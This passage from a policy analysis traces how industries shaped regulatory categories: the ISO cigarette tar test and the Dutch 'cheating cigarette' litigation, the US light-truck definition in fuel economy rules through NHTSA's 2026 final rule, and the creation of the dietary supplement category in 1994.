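In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, Baker (2014) accuses Bialous and Yach of relying on a few selective quotations. The reply dates from 2001, despite its later publication date. Baker has the better argument about where the test came from. Bialous and Yach trace both the American and the ISO methods to CORESTA, but the FTC, a government agency, specified its standard in 1966, and CORESTA did not publish a similar one until 1969. The industry's influence is much clearer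 in the later revisions than in the original choice of a 35 ml puff.

Baker also gives an innocent reason for the revision that helped Marlboro. Laboratories in different countries had been smoking cigarettes down to different lengths and collecting the smoke in different ways, so their tar figures differed by about 10 percent. ISO adopted a common method in 1991 after many comparisons between laboratories. A common method was a sensible aim, but several were possible, and Philip Morris needed one that gave lower readings.

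Baker's main defense is that the test was only ever meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, not to predict what a smoker would inhale, which varies from person to person and from one cigarette to the next. The FTC made this clear in 1967. Public health scientists had asked for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s, some health authorities chose to set limits using the machine's figures, and the companies cooperated.

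This is accurate about the test's stated purpose, and health authorities do share the blame. But a ranking is only useful to smokers if it reflects how much tar they will inhale. Ventilation made the differences between brands look much larger than they were for anyone who covered the holes. Some of the order in the Australian tests remained under the Canadian method. "Gold" varieties still tended to have a little less tar than "red" ones, probably because they contained less tobacco, but the difference was small compared with what the word "light" suggested.

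The companies also treated the number as more than a ranking. Philip Morris complained about Barclay's 1 mg figure, which was correct if the test only compared cigarettes under fixed conditions. The complaint makes sense only if customers would read "1 mg" as the amount of tar they would inhale. The FTC's guidance encouraged this reading by allowing the figures in advertisements, where few people would think about laboratory conditions.

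Baker also argues that compensation is only partial in the short term, so smokers who switch to a low-tar brand take in somewhat less. That may be right about the first weeks or months, but the long-term evidence that Winnall and colleagues cite matters more. It shows no relationship between machine readings and the risk of most smoking-related diseases.

In 2023, when Belgium's Superior Health Council proposed banning filters, the manufacturers' association Cimabel replied that filters ensure cigarettes "meet the prescribed levels" of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. Everaert and colleagues, who quote this reply, point out that it relies on measurements from the ISO machine. The holes in the filters help cigarettes pass the legal test, but this isn't evidence that the holes protect smokers.

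### The American correction and a new ISO method

The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, concluded in 2001 that the test's yields did not represent what smokers received, because people did not smoke the way the machine did. The FTC withdrew its guidance in December 2008, 42 years after issuing it, and noted that the yields were relatively poor indicators of exposure. Hensel and Robinson write that manufacturers have since been unable to use the test to claim that one product is less harmful than another.

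The method remained in use. In 2012 draft guidance on reporting harmful chemicals in smoke, the Food and Drug Administration cited the old settings as a "non-intense" regime and the Canadian settings as an "intense" one. Using both has some value because the gap between their results shows how much a brand's reading depends on its filter holes. Massachusetts had also written its own method, which draws a 45 ml puff every 30 seconds and blocks half the holes.

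Removing the misleading words from packets did less than regulators had hoped. Australian companies stopped using "light" and "mild" in 2006 under a legal settlement, then switched to words such as "smooth" and "fine" and kept the familiar packet colors. Plain packaging removed the colors in 2012, but the color names remained. Winnall and colleagues found that gold varieties still had more ventilation than red ones in 2023, so customers who remembered what gold had meant could still use the name to find cigarettes with lower tar readings on the machine. A newer Australian law also bans color names.

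Change also came from inside ISO. The British standards body proposed a new smoking regime, and ISO's tobacco committee set up a working group in 2007 (ISO, 2014). Governments and the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty had also asked for data from more intense smoking. After a study involving 35 laboratories, the committee completed an intense smoking method in 2018, this time with the World Health Organization's participation.

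The introduction to the new standard, ISO's *Cigarettes* (2018), warns that no machine can represent all human smoking, and that anyone who tells smokers a brand is safer because of its lower machine reading is misusing the test. ISO had now accepted the critics' objection to light cigarettes in a standard. But publishing a second method did not remove the first from any law that named it. The committee has since moved into newer products, and ISO lists groups within it for vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches.

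### The Dutch case over "cheating cigarettes"

European Union Directive 2014/40/EU limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them by the older ISO standards.

In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 brands by the Canadian method. According to a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2018), every brand gave at least twice the figures its manufacturer had declared, and some gave more than 20 times those figures. The largest gaps were in brands with low official readings and heavily ventilated filters. The Dutch began calling the product a *sjoemelsigaret*, or cheating cigarette.

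The Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, asked the country's product safety authority, the NVWA, to enforce the limits with a more realistic method. The NVWA refused because the law prescribed the ISO method. The foundation sued, and the Rotterdam court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In February 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the ISO method was valid and bound the manufacturers, but that authorities could not enforce it against private individuals, as Agence Europe's *Filter cigarettes, ISO method for determining maximum emission levels of harmful substances* reported. This was because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, where it publishes its laws.

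The Rotterdam court ruled in November 2022 that the method was also inconsistent with the directive, because it took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The court ordered the NVWA to enforce the limits but didn't choose a replacement method. DutchNews.nl (2022) quotes the court as saying that finding one was up to the European Commission.

The Dutch government agreed with the foundation about the science but still appealed. The state secretary for health explained in a letter to the lower house of parliament that enforcement would need a firmer legal basis to survive further court cases (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Philip Morris, Japan Tobacco International and BAT also appealed. The next year, the government described the prescribed method as developed by the tobacco industry and the alternative as much more realistic (Tweede Kamer, *Tabaksbeleid*, 2023). By then the government's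 scientists, its health ministry and the campaigners all thought the test was misleading, but none of them had the right to revise it.

The appeal tribunal sent more questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on April 21, 2026. According to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), when an EU health law refers to international standards, people must be able to read them free of charge, and the EU has to pay for this. This helps anyone who wants to check a test method written by a private body. But the court ruled that the foundation could not demand a different method, because it had gained access to the standards during the case.

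On October 13, 2026, the Dutch tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that no further appeal is possible. Wanda de Kanter, who chairs the foundation, called the ruling "incomprehensible and unjust" in TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the campaign's own website. The foundation had started the case to find out whether cigarettes gave smokers more tar than the law allowed, but the article notes that it came to depend on whether unpublished standards had legal force.

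The EU's legal test for cigarette emissions is therefore still the ISO method, which uses a 35 ml puff once a minute with the ventilation holes open. Only new legislation can change it. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it intended to propose revising the tobacco rules that year, and it opened a public consultation in May. A spokesperson has declined to confirm that the proposal will come in December, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

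Changing the method would also mean reconsidering the limits. *Een vergelijking tussen de WHO Intense-methode en de ISO methode*, a study commissioned by the NVWA, tested Dutch brands with the World Health Organization's intense method. Three brands met the nicotine limit, and none met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide. Every brand in the study would therefore become illegal if the EU adopted that method and kept its present limits. Raising the limits enough for those brands to pass would keep the same cigarettes on sale, although the test itself would be more realistic.

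## Light trucks in American fuel economy law, 1975–2026

American fuel economy regulators have been able to revise their definition of a light truck since the 1970s, unlike the Dutch officials, who had no authority to write the better cigarette test they wanted. For most of that time, the American regulators changed the definition very little, while more and more family vehicles came to qualify as trucks.

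### Why trucks have their own standard

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo drove up fuel prices. The Act requires each manufacturer to reach an average fuel economy across the vehicles it sells in a model year, so a company can sell inefficient vehicles if it also sells enough efficient ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets separate averages for "passenger automobiles" and "non-passenger automobiles", commonly called cars and light trucks, and the truck standard is easier to meet.

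Having two standards made sense. A vehicle that hauls gravel or tows a horse trailer needs a stronger frame and a more powerful engine than a family sedan, and both increase fuel use. Trucks also made up only 19.3 percent of the light-vehicle market in 1975 (NHTSA, 2025).

The carmakers also wanted lenient treatment for trucks. Daniel Sperling and Deborah Gordon write in *Two Billion Cars* that Detroit's carmakers lobbied to exempt light trucks, which at the time mostly belonged to businesses and farms. Giberson quotes this passage in *Congress Didn't Intend to Create SUVs* and disputes how much the lobbying explains, but not that it happened.

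Popular histories of the SUV often single out American Motors, which then owned Jeep, as having shaped the definition. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence about Philip Morris and the tar test. American Motors had an obvious motive, and one clause in the Act fits a Jeep closely. It excludes from the car class certain vehicles "capable of off-highway operation", even if their main purpose is to carry people. But neither fact shows what the company did. NHTSA names Ford and International Harvester as companies that told it in 1977 that its proposed off-road measurements would work, and does not mention American Motors. International Harvester had much the same interest, because it made the Scout, a rival to the Jeep.

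### What counted as a truck from 1977

Under the Act, a car is a vehicle "manufactured primarily for transporting not more than 10 individuals". NHTSA interpreted "primarily" as "chiefly". Interpreting it as "substantially" would have made almost every vehicle a car, including most pickups, because carrying people is a substantial part of what these vehicles do. NHTSA then looked for design features that indicated another chief purpose. A vehicle counted as a truck if it could carry more than ten people, contained temporary living quarters, had an open cargo bed, or had more room for cargo than for passengers. It also counted if the owner could remove the seats to leave a flat cargo floor.

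NHTSA included removable seats in the rule because of vans. In 1977 a passenger van had the same chassis, springs and suspension as a cargo van, and NHTSA explained that removable seats would not have been enough without this shared construction. But the rule's test was about the seats. NHTSA later widened it to cover vehicles with three rows of seats if the back rows fold or stow flat. A large family SUV could then qualify as a truck partly because it had a third row of seats.

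Off-road vehicles could qualify in another way. Congress required them to have either four-wheel drive or a maximum loaded weight above 6,000 pounds, plus another significant feature designed for off-road driving. NHTSA chose high ground clearance as that feature, and a vehicle had to meet four of these five minimums:

- a running clearance of 20 centimeters, measured under the body
- an axle clearance of 18 centimeters
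- an approach angle of 28 degrees, which limits how steep a slope the front bumper can clear
- a breakover angle of 14 degrees, which limits how sharp a ridge can pass under the middle
- a departure angle of 20 degrees, the equivalent of the approach angle at the rear

NHTSA arrived at these values by comparing vehicles driven only on roads with vehicles also driven off-road. In 1977 the features were a reasonable proxy for a vehicle's purpose, but a manufacturer could add most of them to a vehicle meant for taking children to school.

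### How one crossover can rescue two averages

An example shows why a manufacturer would bother. In the late 1990s, the standards were 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) for cars and 20.7 for trucks. Suppose a company sold equal numbers of a 30 mpg car, a 24 mpg crossover (an SUV built much like a car) and an 18.5 mpg pickup.

The law uses a harmonic mean, which averages the fuel each vehicle burns over the same distance. Over 100 miles, the 30-mpg car burns 3.33 gallons and the 24-mpg crossover burns 4.17. The average is 3.75 gallons, or 26.7 mpg. The ordinary average of 30 and 24 is 27, which overstates how far the two vehicles travel on their fuel.

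| The crossover counts as | Car average (27.5 needed) | Truck average (20.7 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| a car | 26.7, fails | 18.5, fails |
| a truck | 30.0, passes | 20.9, passes |

No vehicle has changed, and the average for all three is 23.2 mpg in both cases. The crossover's 24 mpg lies between the two standards, so it pulls the car average down and the truck average up.

With the crossover in the car class, the company would have to raise the crossover to about 25.4 mpg and the pickup to 20.7, or sell a different mix of vehicles, to comply. If it moves the crossover into the truck class instead, the truck fleet would still pass with the crossover at 23.5 mpg. The company could therefore add height or all-wheel drive that lowers the crossover's fuel economy by up to half a mile per gallon and still comply, so in this case a law meant to save fuel rewards a change that uses more.

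NHTSA has since replaced the flat figures with curves. Since model year 2011, each vehicle's target has depended on its footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four tires, and vehicles with larger footprints have lower targets. But cars and trucks have separate curves, so a vehicle's class still affects the target its manufacturer has to meet.

### The reclassification of 2011

NHTSA also moved small two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car class from model year 2011. Under the Act, an off-road vehicle must have four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds. These SUVs had neither, so they could not qualify regardless of their ground clearance.

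After the change, manufacturers could still easily get crossovers classified as trucks, because many have all-wheel drive, which NHTSA treats as equivalent to four-wheel drive. A company could sell the two-wheel-drive version of an SUV as a car and the all-wheel-drive version as a truck, provided that the latter met four of the five clearance minimums.

NHTSA considered changing the definition further in its 2010 and 2012 rules, but decided to watch the market instead. It recognized that manufacturers might redesign vehicles to qualify as trucks and get a lower fuel economy target. The truck share had shown no clear trend until then, but afterwards it rose steadily and sharply, reaching 64.7 percent in model year 2024.

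### NHTSA's verdict on its own definition

In December 2025 NHTSA proposed to rewrite the definition of a light truck. It found that 68 percent of new light vehicles met the existing definition, but that most of these could not realistically drive off road and were of little use for moving cargo. It concluded that manufacturers had designed most of them to carry passengers and had added features "solely to meet regulatory definitions".

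Manufacturers had reported only enough data to show that each vehicle qualified as a light truck, so NHTSA added details from owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets, and checked every 2024 model against every way of qualifying. Some vehicles met the weight or four-wheel-drive condition and exactly four of the five clearance minimums. Of these, 98.9 percent failed the minimum for approach angle, and the other 1.1 percent all belonged to one model line. About two-thirds had an approach angle below 20 degrees, compared with the required 28, and some manufacturers had gone as low as 14.

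A low nose cuts air resistance on the highway, but it is also the first part of a vehicle to hit a rock or a steep bank. NHTSA inferred that manufacturers gave up the one clearance that reduced fuel economy and kept the other four to stay in the truck class. An AI developer might similarly keep a model just under a compute threshold.

The pattern is good evidence that the definition influenced design, but weaker evidence of motive. Many buyers like to sit high, and a company trying to please them and save fuel might build a tall vehicle with a low nose under any rule. NHTSA acknowledges that buyers prefer such vehicles, and it had no document comparable to the Philip Morris memo about Marlboro.

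NHTSA's conclusion also suited the administration's politics. The same proposal blamed fuel economy rules for raising car prices and distorting the market, and unnecessary features on crossovers were a useful example. That political interest is a reason to be careful with the claim about motive, though it doesn't affect the measured angles.

### Did the definition create the SUV?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments To National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026), which the carmakers' trade association submitted in February, attribute the truck share to buyers who wanted more seats, towing, cargo space and off-road ability than sedans and coupes offered. The association added that Congress had never tied the truck class to a particular market share, so a rise from 19.3 to 64.7 percent was no reason to change the definition. This reading of the Act is correct, but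 a definition can still stop serving its purpose if vehicles without the relevant abilities fill the class.

Giberson objects that Sperling and Gordon give Congress too much credit and neglect rising incomes and changing gasoline prices. The objection has some merit, because a rule that stays nearly the same for decades can't by itself explain why truck sales rose faster in some years than in others. SUVs have also become very popular in Europe, where the American definition has no legal force.

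But the rules also affected demand. Sperling and Gordon note that minivans were cheaper to make and buy because they faced looser fuel economy, emissions and safety rules and were exempt from the "gas guzzler" tax. Some customers who chose a minivan over a station wagon were therefore responding to a price that the definition had helped to lower. NHTSA also blames the separate standards for the near disappearance of station wagons, which counted as cars. Standards for cars became stricter after 2011, so manufacturers had more to gain from having vehicles classed as trucks at about the time the truck share began its steady rise.

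The available evidence doesn't separate these causes well. It shows more clearly that the definition affected how manufacturers built SUVs than that it caused Americans to buy them. Estimating the effect on sales would require something like comparing sales of the same models before and after they changed class, adjusting for fuel prices and incomes. The approach-angle figures don't allow this comparison because they cover only one model year.

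### What the carmakers asked for

NHTSA proposed to drop axle clearance and require all four of the other minimums, including the 28-degree approach angle. A folding third row would no longer qualify a vehicle as a truck, because NHTSA now regarded three rows of seats as a sign that the vehicle was for carrying people. Vehicles could qualify through a new "light-duty work factor", a weighted sum of their payload and towing capacities. The changes would begin with model year 2028.

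The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted several years of lead time. Model year 2028 could begin as early as January 2, 2027, and moving a vehicle to the car class would also subject it to stricter emissions rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The request was reasonable because companies plan their vehicles years in advance.

The association wanted NHTSA to leave the rule on off-road ability alone until the agency had done a new study. It pointed out that people also drive off road on sand, snow and dirt tracks, where a steep approach angle may not matter much, and that NHTSA had no direct evidence that the disputed vehicles couldn't drive on any of these surfaces. The minimums in the rule came from a comparison of 1970s vehicles. NHTSA had shown that most of the disputed vehicles fell short on one measurement, but it had not tested whether they got stuck.

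The association's alternatives were harder to justify. If NHTSA dropped axle clearance, the association wanted it to accept vehicles that met three of the remaining four minimums, so that most could keep their low front ends. As a fallback, it proposed lowering the minimum approach angle to between 18 and 20 degrees, which it described as "consistent with many vehicles currently classified under the off-highway criteria". Like the peanut butter makers who requested 87 percent peanuts, the association based its proposed threshold on what companies already sold.

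For hauling, the association preferred a simple towing test with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. It argued that a vehicle built to tow about that much generally needs changes that affect fuel economy, such as larger brakes, more cooling and a stronger engine. This request is better justified, because it ties the truck class to the reason for giving trucks an easier standard. It would also replace NHTSA's formula with a published industry method for measuring towing.

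Manufacturers could design vehicles to meet a work factor as well. The association noted that NHTSA had counted vehicles up to 200 pounds short of its proposed threshold of 5,500 as qualifying because it assumed companies would improve them. Extra towing capacity is at least useful to trailer owners, whereas clearance added only to help a vehicle qualify does little for anyone but the manufacturer.

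### The final rule of September 2026

NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), changes both the classification of vehicles and the mileage standards. The agency's administrator signed it on September 25, 2026.

The new classification starts in model year 2030, two years later than NHTSA had proposed, according to *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* (송, 2026), a report for the Korean news site inews24. Vehicles that qualify as trucks through off-road ability will have to meet all four remaining clearance minimums, though vehicles can still qualify separately through hauling and towing ability. Carmakers got more time, but not a rule requiring only three of the four minimums. The Department of Transportation expects the mix to go from about 30 percent cars and 70 percent trucks to the reverse. Most of the vehicles that change class will be SUVs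 that remain on sale.

The same rule weakened the mileage standards. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reported that NHTSA now expects them to require a fleet average of about 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the previous administration's rules. The average in 2024 was about 30.1. The government said the change would cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, replied that Americans would spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline, citing NHTSA's own analysis. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which was still reviewing the details, said NHTSA had "made the right call" on the rule's direction.

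Moving crossovers into the car class lowers the average fuel economy of both fleets, as the worked example shows in reverse, and NHTSA said in its proposal that it would adjust the target curves to allow for this. A regulator can offset much of the effect of correcting a category by adjusting the targets, so a more accurate truck definition doesn't mean that Americans will burn less fuel than under the old rules.

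The new definition seems likely to burden companies that sell many crossovers more than those that sell mostly large pickups. 송 reports NHTSA's estimate that Hyundai's required average will rise from 34.9 mpg in model year 2029 to 38.5 in 2030. Two crossovers, the Tucson and the Santa Fe, account for about 40 percent of Hyundai's American sales. These figures come from a model of future sales and could change.

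For now, a company that misses its target will not pay a fine, because Congress set the penalties to zero in July 2025. A later Congress could restore them. The definition could also change before it has much effect, because model year 2030 can begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

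## Dietary supplements as a new legal category, 1976–2026

Carmakers had to classify each crossover as a car or a truck, the two classes Congress had already defined. American makers of vitamin pills and herbal capsules faced a similar choice between food and drug, and came to dislike both. In 1994 they persuaded Congress to create a third class for their products.

### What a pill's class decided

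A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the FDA that it is safe. A company can sell a food without asking, and if the FDA thinks the food is dangerous, the FDA has to prove it. Food additives, the substances manufacturers add to food, fall under the stricter rule. The class also determines what the label may claim. Ozcan and Gurses, in *Playing Cat and Mouse*, compare the classes, including the one Congress added in 1994:

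| | Drug | Food additive | Food | Supplement (since 1994) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs FDA approval before sale | yes | yes | no | no |
| Who has the burden of proof on safety | manufacturer | manufacturer | FDA | FDA |
| May claim to treat a disease | yes | no | no | no |
| May claim to affect the body's structure or function | yes | no | yes, through its nutritional value | yes, nutritional or not |

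In the 1940s the FDA classified supplements as foods or drugs case by case. A pill was a food if it had taste, aroma or nutritive value, but it became a drug if its label carried a claim such as "calcium builds strong bones". In 1948 the Supreme Court let the FDA also consider what a company wrote to health food stores about its products, so a leaflet could make a pill a drug even if its ingredients stayed the same.

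### The vitamin amendment of 1976

Vitamins became very popular in the 1960s, partly because Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, promoted them. The FDA thought most people didn't need them. In 1968 it proposed a label stating that ordinary foods supplied vitamins and minerals in "abundant amounts", but it withdrew the proposal in 1970 after the agency and Congress received more than 50,000 letters. When the FDA then tried to require prescriptions for high doses of vitamins A and D, Congress received more than a million letters.

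Health food stores organized much of this mail. The National Health Federation, an interest group for supplements, warned store owners that the FDA's rules would hurt their business and sent them pamphlets, letters and pens for their customers. Some drug companies that sold vitamins, including Merck and Pfizer, joined the campaign.

Three supplement groups also sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court suspended the new rules for six months. By then, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who wrote popular books on nutrition, had heard from worried customers and store owners at meetings the industry helped arrange. He proposed an amendment that 44 other senators supported, and Congress passed it in 1976. According to Ozcan and Gurses, the amendment moved supplements from the drug class to the food class, although the FDA could still act against a pill sold as a treatment for disease. In 1979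 the FDA tried to regulate vitamins as over-the-counter drugs but gave up after more protests.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA during the earlier fight, later said that the agency could have beaten the health food industry but lost to "pressure from the American people". He blamed flyers claiming that the FDA wanted to make vitamins and minerals prescription drugs. The flyers exaggerated a real proposal that covered only high doses of two vitamins.

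### The FDA's food additive argument

In 1983 a vitamin E solution for infants, E-Ferol, killed 38 babies. Later in the decade, 37 people died and about 1,500 fell ill after taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people used for depression and bodybuilding. Newspapers and politicians blamed the FDA for failing to protect the public, and the agency began to seize more products.

The FDA could not require proof of safety before sale for ordinary foods, so it tried to classify some supplements as food additives, which did need such proof. It argued that a gelatin capsule is a food and that whatever a company puts inside has been added to it. In 1988 it seized black currant oil from Traco Labs on this theory. Traco's Sidney Tracy told Congress that such theories belonged in *Alice in Wonderland*. The reasoning was strained, since customers buy the capsule to get the oil, and it would have made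 almost any supplement in a gelatin capsule a food additive.

The FDA also used a 1990 law on nutrition labels to block health claims. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah complained that the agency rejected three-quarters of the claims supplement makers proposed. Many of them deserved rejection. A list the FDA published in 1993 included claims that raw thymus prevents AIDS and that shark cartilage eradicates tumors.

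By this time the companies and the FDA had swapped arguments. In the 1970s the companies had argued that a pill was food because it contained nutrients normally found in the body, while the FDA had argued that it was a drug because of what people took it for. Now the FDA based its argument on what the capsule contained. The companies based theirs on use, because people took herbs and large doses of vitamins for benefits that a normal diet did not offer. Each side chose the feature that supported the classification it wanted, as the peanut butter companies had with hydrogenated oil. Both features matter, however, since a vitamin C pill contains the same nutrient as an orange and many people take it as a medicine.

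### How the companies' customers reached Congress

As long as supplements were either foods or drugs, the FDA could try to reclassify them again. In 1992 manufacturers formed the Nutritional Health Alliance to campaign for a new class. Hatch was a natural ally because Utah was the center of supplement manufacturing and he had a significant personal investment in a distributor there. More than 80 manufacturers contributed to his reelection campaign. That year Hatch won a one-year suspension of the labeling rules for supplements, which gave the companies time to organize.

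The industry spent more than $2 million on lobbying, but Ozcan and Gurses think its customers mattered more. Two companies, GNC and Tree of Life, paid for about 4,000 in-store stands where shoppers could read about the issue and send a letter to Congress. In 1993, 6,000 stores held a "blackout" day, covering their supplements with black cloth and refusing to sell them. A television commercial showed armed agents arresting the actor Mel Gibson over a bottle of vitamin C. Ozcan and Gurses say the campaign produced 2.5 million letters and was the second-largest letter-writing campaign in American history, after the one over the Vietnam War.

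The advertisements were usually about vitamins and included little about amino acids such as L-tryptophan. One told people to write to Congress or "kiss your vitamins goodbye". Vitamin C was the easiest product to defend, and a law passed to save it would cover all the others.

Ozcan and Gurses reconstructed both campaigns from 375 trade journal articles, 80 law journal articles, more than 100 newspaper articles, 11 books, six congressional hearings and 47 interviews. They sorted what each side said and did by tactic, and found the same sequence in the 1970s and the 1990s. The companies first linked supplements to values many Americans already held, above all freedom of choice. They then warned customers that they would lose their supplements unless they acted at once, and used the stores to direct the response at Congress, which could overrule the FDA and was answerable to voters.

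The FDA relied on scientific evidence, warnings about quackery, and product seizures, which made it look arrogant to many people. It asked the drug industry for help, but drug companies were divided because many of them already made supplements. Consumer and medical groups supported the agency, but the lobbyist Tony Podesta recalled that they "did not have a grassroots movement".

Stigler had expected the effort of learning the details to keep ordinary people out of such fights. The stores removed most of the effort by handing customers an explanation, a letter and an address. Any industry whose customers like its product, including AI, could try the same thing.

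The study is more convincing about what happened than about why Congress acted. Members of Congress often began their remarks by mentioning the mail, and Schmidt's explanation of the earlier defeat also fits the study's account. But Ozcan and Gurses studied only one industry, and they acknowledge that the growth of alternative medicine may have helped. Nobody can say whether Hatch would have succeeded with far fewer letters. Some of the evidence also comes from participants. The study's list of FDA raids, which describes terrorized employees, is from *Life Extension* magazine, and the first raid on the list was on the Life Extension Foundation.

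The companies' intent and actions are much better documented here than in the whiskey case. Carpenter and Moss's test is still inconclusive, because it would normally measure the public interest by the statute's aims, and the companies changed the statute. Whether the public lost therefore depends on whether the new law was a good one.

### What Congress wrote in 1994

In August 1994 the Senate debated an amendment by Hatch and Senator Tom Harkin. Senator Edward Kennedy had doubts about several provisions but hoped for a compromise, and he spoke of the "legitimate concerns" of the many citizens who used supplements (Congressional Record, 1994). The bill became law on October 25 as the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (U.S. Congress, 1994).

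Under the Act, a dietary supplement is a product, other than tobacco, that people take to supplement their diet and that contains at least one of these:

- a vitamin
- a mineral
- an herb or other botanical
- an amino acid
- another "dietary substance for use by man" that supplements the diet by increasing total dietary intake
- a derivative of any of these

Unlike the standard of identity for peanut butter, this definition gives no recipe or amounts. The fifth item could cover a great deal or very little, depending on what "dietary" means.

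The Act also declared that supplement ingredients are not food additives, which ended the argument about gelatin. According to the law firm Venable (1996), the FDA can still call a supplement unsafe, mainly if it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury when people use it as the label directs. The agency can also do so if the supplement contains an ingredient that nobody sold in the United States before October 15, 1994, and there is too little information to give reasonable assurance that the ingredient is safe. In each case, the government has the burden of proof. A company with a new ingredient generally has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling it, but doesn't need the agency's approval.

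Supplement makers also gained the right to say on labels how a product affects the structure or function of the body, so a claim about calcium and strong bones no longer makes a pill a drug. They still can't write "cures cancer" or "treats arthritis", the examples in FindLaw's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act Summary*.

The Act left the FDA in charge of policing supplements but gave it less power to do so. David Kessler, its commissioner at the time, called the Act his "greatest failure" at the agency. Ozcan and Gurses write that the Act also ended the FDA's sole authority by making a new office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a second regulator. This overstates the change, because the office's job was to promote and coordinate research, according to the text of the Act reproduced in the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *IV. Appendixes*.

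### The market and the safety record since

In 1994, the American supplement industry had about $4 billion in sales and 4,000 products. By 2022 it was worth more than $40 billion and sold as many as 80,000 products, according to *What Should Dietary Supplement Oversight Look Like in the US?* (Richardson, Akkas and Cadwallader, 2022). Prices roughly doubled over that time, so sales grew about fivefold in real terms.

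The Act probably caused part of this growth. In the sales figures that Ozcan and Gurses compiled, supplement sales grew 25 percent between 1990 and 1993, slightly less than the 29 percent growth in sales of over-the-counter drugs. Between 1994 and 1997, supplement sales rose about two and a half times, while sales of over-the-counter drugs again rose by 29 percent. But the figures come from various industry sources, so the jump in supplement sales from $5 billion to $8.2 billion in 1995 may partly reflect a change in what was counted.

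Supporters of the Act value it for access, low cost and choice. During the campaign, they warned that testing each ingredient like a drug would cost $200 million and ruin small companies. The figure came from a talk-show host, but a company really can't recover the cost of a large trial on vitamin C if every competitor can sell the same vitamin. Some supplements clearly help people. At a meeting transcribed in FDA's *Public Meeting* (2026), even Jensen Jose of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants tighter rules, mentioned folate for preventing birth defects and iron for anemia. At the same meeting, Daniel Fabricant, head of the trade group Natural Products Association, called supplements one of the safest products the FDA regulates, "if not the safest".

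The available data can't settle whether Fabricant is right. From 2004 to 2013, the FDA received over 15,000 reports of illness or injury that people linked to supplements, including 339 deaths and almost 4,000 hospital stays. These are small numbers for products that most American adults use, and a report doesn't prove that the supplement caused the harm. But Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 2 percent of such problems get reported, and companies don't have to tell the FDA what they sell or what is in it.

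Placing the burden of proof on the FDA has had clearer effects. The agency took seven years to ban ephedra, an ingredient associated with strokes and deaths, and seven years to win its case against a stimulant related to amphetamine. Under the rule for drugs, the sellers would have had to prove these ingredients safe before selling them. Companies can also avoid notifying the FDA of a new ingredient by deciding for themselves that it is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), an exemption written for food. By 2016 the FDA had received just over 900 notices, far fewer than it expected.

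Another weakness of the argument from choice is that people can only choose well if they know what they are buying. Jose cited a survey by the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, an industry group, in which almost half of consumers wrongly believed that the government regulates supplements the same way as drugs. One reform that Richardson and colleagues describe would require companies to give the FDA a list of their products and ingredients. It would not remove any products from sale, and some companies support it, so it is hard to oppose on grounds of access.

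### What counts as a "dietary substance"

The open-ended item in the 1994 definition became more important as companies learned to make ingredients with engineered microbes and cell cultures. On March 27, 2026, the FDA held a public meeting to discuss that item, as Fabricant's association had asked. By then, the FDA estimated the industry's annual sales at more than $60 billion.

Cara Welch, who directs the FDA's supplement office, said the agency had used a dictionary to interpret "dietary substance" because Congress left little explanation. On this reading, the term means something people commonly eat or drink. Selling a substance in a supplement doesn't make it dietary, because a company could then make any chemical qualify by putting it in a pill.

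Industry speakers wanted a reading broad enough to include substances with no history in food. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FDA Considers Modernizing Dietary Supplements’ Regulatory Pathway* (2026), they argued that Congress meant the item as a catch-all, and that a list in the legislative history includes substances that had not been part of the human diet. Jose replied that the word "dietary" would then add nothing, and quoted a committee report of Hatch's that ties the term to the food supply. Jose has the better argument about the wording, but the industry's complaint about the result is reasonable, since a safe new compound can fail the test only because nobody has eaten it before.

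Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's deputy commissioner for food, spoke of cutting red tape, while Welch insisted that any new reading must fit the words of the Act. The agency received nearly 1,000 written comments. Welch was still reviewing the interpretation in October and hoped to publish separate draft guidance on it, according to *FDA reexamining dietary substance definition as industry seeks clarity on novel ingredients* (Masterson, 2026).

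The FDA has moved faster on related questions. In October 2026 it issued final guidance on how companies should show the identity and safety of new ingredients. *NDI notifications* (Daniells, 2026) describes the guidance as more flexible than before. The agency is also seeking to make companies notify it when they use the GRAS exemption (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

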